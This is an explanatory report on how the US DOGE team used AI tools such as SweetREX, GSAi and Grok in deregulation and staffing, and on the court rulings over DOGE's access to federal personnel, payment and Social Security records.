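The deadline of 20 January 2026 passed without anything close to the 100,000 repeals DOGE had targeted. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration published a regulatory plan in July 2026 that targets 702 rules. Each rule would have to remove about 142 sections to reach DOGE's target, and these were still plans. The administration projects that they will save $1.5 trillion, so it was still pursuing deregulation after missing the target.

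It is not known whether SweetREX contributed to any repeal. In July 2025 a White House spokesman said that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit". In 2026 FedScoop's source said that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices, showed whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation. HUD does not list SweetREX in its public inventory of AI uses and did not answer FedScoop's questions about it.

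The closest thing to a confirmed result comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to Democracy Forward, the department released records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents, which explain how an agency interprets or applies the law. An agency can usually withdraw guidance without asking for public comment, so this was much easier than repealing a regulation.

HUD has withheld much of the evidence that could settle the matter. WIRED reported in July 2026 that the department had refused to release more than 100 documents that Democracy Forward requested. HUD relied mostly on an exemption that protects officials' frank discussions before a decision, and described some of the files as "deliberative AI input" or a draft of an AI prompt.

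John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that no such exemption for AI exists, because computers have no need for candor. Harper warns in *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy* that the same argument could hide almost any policy on which officials consult a chatbot. Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School was more sympathetic. He compared some uses of AI to an ordinary web search, which officials do not disclose, though he thought it good practice to say when AI had helped assess a policy. The comparison seems reasonable for casual questions, but it fits badly with an 8,000-word prompt that sets the standard for reviewing a whole department's regulations.

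AI rulemaking has spread beyond the DOGE team at HUD. Scott Langmack, who worked with Sweet there, now describes himself on LinkedIn as executive director of deregulation AI at OMB. At the Transportation Department, staff watched a demonstration in which Gemini produced something resembling a proposed rule, though one of them told ProPublica that the draft seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The presenter was not very worried about hallucinations because employees would check the drafts.

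### GSAi, the office chatbot

GSAi was a much more ordinary tool, a chatbot that the General Services Administration (GSA) tested with about 150 of its employees in February 2025 and extended to about 1,500 in March. Employees used it much like ChatGPT and could choose among models including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 and Meta's Llama 3.2. *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) summarizes WIRED's reporting on the tool.

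DOGE probably did not start GSA's chatbot project. WIRED's sources said that the chatbot had been in the works for months and that DOGE, then less than two months old, greatly accelerated the release. In its launch announcement, GSA said it built the tool because staff had asked for it and commercial products might not meet the government's security and privacy requirements.

An internal memo suggested using the GSAi chatbot to draft emails, prepare talking points, summarize text and write code. It told employees not to enter personal information or anything nonpublic, including internal emails and work products. DOGE reportedly hoped to use the chatbot later to analyze contracts and procurement data. But the memo's March rules barred employees from entering unpublished contract files, and there is no evidence that GSAi chose any contracts for cancellation.

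One employee told WIRED that the chatbot was "about as good as an intern" and gave generic answers. GSA's acting head, Stephen Ehikian, compared generative AI in government to giving every worker a personal computer. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, called the tool "a start". GSA had dismissed more than 1,000 employees the month before. Nolan suggests that a chatbot could help justify such cuts by making the remaining staff more productive, but neither the memo nor the announcement gives this as the chatbot's purpose.

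GSA planned from the beginning to share the tool with other agencies. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies.

### Did AI help decide who lost their job?

On 22 February 2025 federal employees received an email asking "What did you do last week?" and requesting five bullet points in reply. Musk announced that not replying would count as resignation. Two days later NBC News, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the plan, reported that a language model would assess whether each person's work was necessary based on the replies. Musk publicly described the email as a basic check that employees existed and could answer, which would not require a language model.

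Employees' use of AI to answer the emails is better documented. One HUD employee gave the instructions to ChatGPT and sent back 20 pages of gibberish, according to Natanson and Kornfield (2025), whose account of the year draws on messages and interviews with more than 1,200 current and former federal workers. Within two months, most agencies had told their staff to ignore the emails.

WIRED reported in February 2025 that DOGE staff appeared to be revising AutoRIF, an old Defense Department program that helps agencies carry out layoffs, or "reductions in force" (RIFs). Federal layoffs follow set rules, based on factors such as length of service and veteran status, that ordinary software can apply without AI. The report did not establish that the new version used AI.

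In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was looking at AI to improve its administration but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. Its reply did not directly address the alleged monitoring.

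None of these three reports identifies an employee whom an agency dismissed because of an AI assessment. Nearly 300,000 people were forced out of the federal workforce in 2025. The methods that Natanson and Kornfield describe did not require AI: an offer to resign, the closure of whole offices, and form letters telling thousands of recent hires that they were dismissed for poor performance. One Veterans Affairs supervisor texted a fired employee that the stated reason was untrue.

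AI may still have influenced some decisions out of public view. Democracy Forward announced in *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used* that it had sued HUD and the State Department for records on the use of AI to eliminate jobs and monitor employees. In a related records case against four agencies, OPM's *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), the government denied every allegation it did not specifically admit. Defendants routinely answer lawsuits this way, so the denial is weak evidence about what the agencies did.

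## What records did DOGE obtain, and what have the courts ruled?

Under Trump's order of January 2025, DOGE staff soon gained access to personnel files, Social Security records, student-loan data and federal payment systems. Unions and states began suing within weeks. The cases about this access concern who could see the records. They do not settle what any AI system did with them, and there is much less evidence about that.

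### Why people objected to the access

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. The data that the government said DOGE needed included background checks, medical files and banking information, according to *Judge* (Rogelberg, 2026). The student-loan records include borrowers' income and assets, tax information, driver's license details, marital and citizenship status, and their relatives' finances, according to an opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland.

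Musk argued that DOGE had to connect the government's databases to find fraud. "These databases don't talk to each other," he told Fox News in February 2025, calling this the biggest weakness that fraudsters could exploit. The argument has some force, since an agency can't notice that it is paying a dead person if another agency holds the death record. But the Privacy Act already regulates such comparisons, often requiring a written agreement between the agencies first.

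Critics worried that private-sector engineers without clearances might keep sensitive files on their own devices, and that a central database would be a better target for hackers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represents workers in the OPM case, pointed out that a 2015 breach at OPM had exposed the personal information of 22.1 million people. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy nonprofit, told Fortune that combining so much information would give the government "unprecedented power and control".

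The Privacy Act generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without that person's written consent. One exception lets an agency share records with its own employees who need them for their work. Much of the litigation is therefore about whether DOGE staff were employees of the agencies whose records they saw, and whether they needed those records for their work.

The main rulings are these:

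| Records | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Personnel files at OPM | October 2026: access was unlawful, remedy undecided |
| Treasury payment systems | September 2026: case dismissed |
| Social Security records | June 2025: Supreme Court allowed access during the case |
| Labor, health and consumer-bureau records | March 2026: judgment for neither side |
| DOGE's own records | October 2026: Supreme Court agreed to hear the case |

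### The personnel records

The American Federation of Government Employees, a second union and several current and former federal workers sued OPM, the US DOGE Service and Musk on 11 February 2025. Judge Denise Cote's *Opinion and Order* (2025), from that June, lists five claims: two under the Privacy Act itself, two under the Administrative Procedure Act, and one that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers.

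The workers needed the Administrative Procedure Act because the Privacy Act does not clearly let a court order an agency to stop sharing records. Under the Privacy Act, individuals can make an agency correct a record or show it to them. They can also sue for damages if the agency broke the law intentionally or willfully and they can prove an actual loss. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency action that is "not in accordance with law". The workers argued that OPM's decision to give DOGE access was such an action because it violated the Privacy Act.

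Cote blocked the access in June 2025 because she thought the workers would probably win. She described some of the DOGE staff as "notably young and inexperienced", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Workers Must Be Named in Data Access Lawsuit, Judge Orders* (2026). In April 2026 she ordered the government to refile its records with the names of 16 DOGE staff members visible, because news reports and court filings had already made those names public.

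On 20 October 2026, she issued a final ruling that OPM had violated two parts of the Privacy Act, one restricting disclosure and one requiring agencies to keep records secure. OPM had given administrator-level permissions to 20 people who had not completed the required privacy training, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). It had also ignored the principle of least privilege, a standard security rule that each user gets only the access their job requires.

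The government argued that it gave access to OPM employees who needed it to modernize the agency. Cote replied that earlier modernization projects had not required personal information, and that the government never showed how the data related to these employees' work. She also found no evidence that a modernization agenda had prompted OPM to give such broad access so quickly. She wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend" the legality of the access.

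Other judges have been more sympathetic to this defense. In a separate Maryland case about OPM, Treasury and Education Department records, the trial judge barred DOGE from the data in March 2025, but the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit threw out that ban in August. The majority thought it plausible that people modernizing an agency's systems would need administrator-level access to them. That is reasonable for some engineers, but harder to apply to 20 people at once with no record of what each was working on. The Fourth Circuit was deciding only whether to keep a temporary ban, and its decisions do not bind Cote's court in New York.

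### Why the case outlived the temporary organization

The government argued that the case was moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make any practical difference. Federal courts can't decide moot cases. The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026) summarizes the government's brief, filed on 7 July 2026, three days after the temporary organization ended. The government wrote that no DOGE agent still had access to the workers' records, that OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted or improperly shared them, and that OPM had introduced new security procedures.

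Cote had rejected a version of this argument before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*, she reasoned that OPM could rescind its new procedures once the workers dropped their case. OPM already had procedures in early 2025, and the dispute was about whether it broke the law despite them.

In October she added that OPM's improvements seemed to follow deadlines in the litigation, which made them weaker evidence of a real change. She also wrote that the temporary organization's end date "narrows, but does not eliminate" the chances of the same thing happening again, citing the clause in Trump's order that kept the rest of the order in force.

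The government won on the *ultra vires* claim, on which the workers had not asked for judgment. Cote's ruling therefore holds OPM responsible for giving DOGE access but does not establish that DOGE exceeded its powers by accepting it.

The judge has not yet decided on a remedy and plans to ask both sides what, if anything, is appropriate. The workers want the government to delete any copies of their data that DOGE agents still have, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). They also asked for an order to stop OPM from giving records to employees merely because they might need them later. In EFF's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, Trujillo (2026) acknowledges that OPM has withdrawn the access but argues that it "should still clean up the cybersecurity mess it created". Deletion may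 be difficult to carry out. OPM says nobody extracted any data, so if copies do exist, it may not know where they are.

### Treasury payments and other agencies

The Treasury case began four days before the OPM one. New York and 18 other states sued over DOGE's access to the systems of the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which sends out most federal payments. The states depend on many of those payments, so they worried that DOGE might block them as well as see private data.

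The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump* covers the early history. On 8 February 2025, a judge handling emergency requests restricted access to career staff of the bureau with the right training and clearances, and told anyone newly excluded to destroy their copies. Judge Jeannette Vargas took over the case and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 21 February. She loosened it in April to allow access for one DOGE member, Ryan Wunderly, after Treasury had met her conditions on training and vetting. In May she allowed access for other DOGE staff on similar terms.

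By then the dispute was narrower than the headlines suggested, because Vargas was willing to let DOGE staff use sensitive systems if Treasury prepared them properly. Treasury met that standard within about two months. This suggests that the safeguards were practical even for an administration in a hurry, though it doesn't excuse the rushed access at the start.

The court dismissed the states' case on 23 September 2026. According to Law360's *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit*, it did so because the end of DOGE had made the claims about access moot and because the states had not alleged that the government ultimately cancelled any funding due to them. The dismissal was a defeat for New York's attorney general, as DiMella (2026) reported in *Biden-appointed judge hands Letitia James setback in latest Trump legal clash*, but the court did not find that the original access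 was lawful.

Less than a month later, in the same federal district, Cote reached the opposite conclusion about what the end of DOGE meant. The two cases had different plaintiffs and evidence. The OPM plaintiffs were suing over their own records, and by October 2026 Cote had more than a year of evidence about how OPM responded to her orders. The results are still somewhat hard to reconcile, but one trial judge's view of mootness does not bind another.

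In a third case, unions and nonprofits sued over records at the labor and health departments and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. On 31 March 2026 Judge John Bates refused to rule for either side without a trial. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*, the parties still disagreed about basic facts, including whether the agencies had changed their access policies for DOGE and whether the DOGE affiliates were really agency employees. DOGE's staffing was confusing, and one person could work for four agencies at once. The affiliates' employment status could determine whether opening a database counted as ordinary work or as an illegal disclosure to an outsider.

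### Social Security

The Social Security Administration holds names, birth details and Social Security numbers for almost everyone in the country, along with earnings, bank and some medical records. In March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland temporarily blocked DOGE's access, comparing its search for fraud to a "fishing expedition". In April she issued a longer injunction that let trained DOGE staff use anonymized data but required them to have a specific reason to see more.

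The government argued that this let a judge decide how an agency's own employees should do their jobs. The unions and retirees who had sued replied that the government had never explained why DOGE needed records with names attached.

On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court paused the injunction and let the agency give its DOGE team access while the case continued. The short order did not settle whether the access was legal, and the majority gave little explanation. The three liberal justices disagreed, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that the government had not shown why it could not wait for the courts to finish.

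Two later developments make the majority's trust in the government look less justified. The first was an August 2025 whistleblower complaint in which Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE staff had put a live copy of the Social Security number database, covering more than 300 million people, in a cloud environment without independent security checks. He did not allege that hackers had taken the data. The agency replied that it stored the data securely, isolated from the internet, and knew of no compromise.

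In a January 2026 court filing, the government corrected several of its earlier statements. It admitted that members of the DOGE team had shared data through Cloudflare, a commercial service that the Social Security Administration had not approved for this purpose. The agency could not establish exactly what they had shared or whether the data was still on Cloudflare. One team member had also signed an agreement with a political advocacy group that wanted to examine state voter rolls, though the agency had not seen evidence that the group received Social Security data. A DOGE employee had also emailed Steve Davis an encrypted file that the agency believed held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people.

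These admissions are stronger evidence than the whistleblower's complaint because the government made them against its own interest. They do not confirm his allegation, which was about a different system. A staff analysis by House Oversight Democrats, which is openly hostile to DOGE, concludes that DOGE personnel broke security protocols and "potentially deceived" agency leaders and federal courts. The filing establishes that some statements to the court were wrong, but it does not establish that anyone intended to deceive it, since the agency's lawyers may not have known what the DOGE team was doing. That would also be worrying, because the legal argument for access assumed that the agency was supervising the team.

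### Did the records go into AI systems?

In the best-known report, on 6 February 2025, the Washington Post cited unnamed people with knowledge of the work as saying that DOGE staff had fed sensitive Education Department data into AI software to look for spending to cut. The data included personal information about people who manage grants and internal financial records. The staff accessed the software through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The department said around that time that its DOGE staff were sworn-in employees with the necessary clearances, which addresses their access to the data more than their use of AI.

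The Maryland court's list of student-loan data covers records that DOGE affiliates could open, while the Post's report described different data. Together, they don't show that DOGE gave a language model the tax details of millions of borrowers.

In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that DOGE was using a customized version of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to analyze government data. Reuters could not determine which data had gone into it. The Department of Homeland Security denied that DOGE had pushed the department's employees to use Grok.

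The documented cases involve material less sensitive than personal records. The leaked code from Veterans Affairs sent contract text to an OpenAI model, and the humanities files show that Fox pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT. Neither case shows that DOGE put a large database of personal records into a language model, but it could have done so without leaving public evidence, particularly at agencies that have not released their files.

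Judge McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants is the only one covered here that deals with AI, and it concerned how the government used ChatGPT's answers. Cote, Vargas, Bates and the Supreme Court dealt with people's access to records. None of them decided whether putting a personal record into a company's language model is a disclosure under the Privacy Act. The answer may depend on the agency's contract with the company, whether the company keeps the data, and whether the employee needed to use the record.

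### Ethics records and outside checks

According to FedScoop's summary of GAO's 2026 work, GAO found that DOGE left few records of ethics training or financial disclosures for its affiliates. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the affiliates followed the rules, although the missing records don't prove that anyone skipped the training or hid an investment. There is reason to doubt that they all complied, because Cote found in the OPM case that people had received access without finishing their privacy training.

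Financial disclosures matter because many DOGE staff came from Musk's companies, some of which compete for government contracts. The House Oversight Democrats warn that people with a stake in those companies could have seen confidential information about competitors or about what agencies planned to buy, though they do not document a case of this. Agencies could at least have used disclosure forms to decide which staff to keep away from which files.

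According to the same analysis, agencies also refused to tell Democratic staff of a Senate committee what their DOGE teams were doing or what data they could access, and some would not acknowledge having a team. The US DOGE Service has no inspector general, the internal watchdog that investigates most large agencies.

### Can the public see DOGE's own records?

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to get DOGE's records from early 2025. FOIA covers federal agencies and units of the Executive Office of the President that have substantial authority independent of the president, but not bodies that only advise him.

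CREW's lawyers argue that DOGE was plainly more than an adviser, citing Trump's statements as evidence that it was "wielding enormous independent authority across the federal government". The administration replies that DOGE is a presidential advisory body and that advisers need confidentiality to do their work. Associated Press' *Supreme Court agrees to hear watchdog lawsuit seeking records* (2026) reports both positions.

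In March 2025, Judge Christopher Cooper ordered DOGE to process CREW's request quickly. He later allowed discovery, which let CREW demand documents and testimony about how much power DOGE had. In June 2025, the Supreme Court found his discovery order too broad and told the lower courts to take more care with the executive branch's internal communications. An appeals court then approved discovery that includes a deposition of Amy Gleason. The administration objects that this ignores the Supreme Court's instructions.

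The Supreme Court agreed on 13 October 2026 to hear the dispute. According to *Can the Public See DOGE's Records?* (Lee, 2026), the question is whether CREW can obtain information that would help establish whether FOIA covers DOGE. *Supreme Court will hear the Trump administration's argument that DOGE is exempt* (Kunzelman, 2026) describes the question more broadly, as whether FOIA covers DOGE. If CREW wins, it gets evidence for its argument, but Cooper still has to decide whether DOGE is an agency. If the government wins, CREW may have to make the same argument mostly from public sources.

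Both sides have a reasonable complaint. CREW can't easily prove how DOGE exercised power without information from inside it. But if DOGE is a group of presidential advisers, discovery would expose some of the communications that Congress meant to protect, before any court had made a final ruling allowing it. McMahon's finding that DOGE staff, rather than the agency's chairman, cancelled the humanities grants seems to help CREW, although it concerns one small agency.

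The administration says DOGE's files fall under the Presidential Records Act instead. If it is right, the public could have to wait up to twelve years after Trump leaves office to see them.
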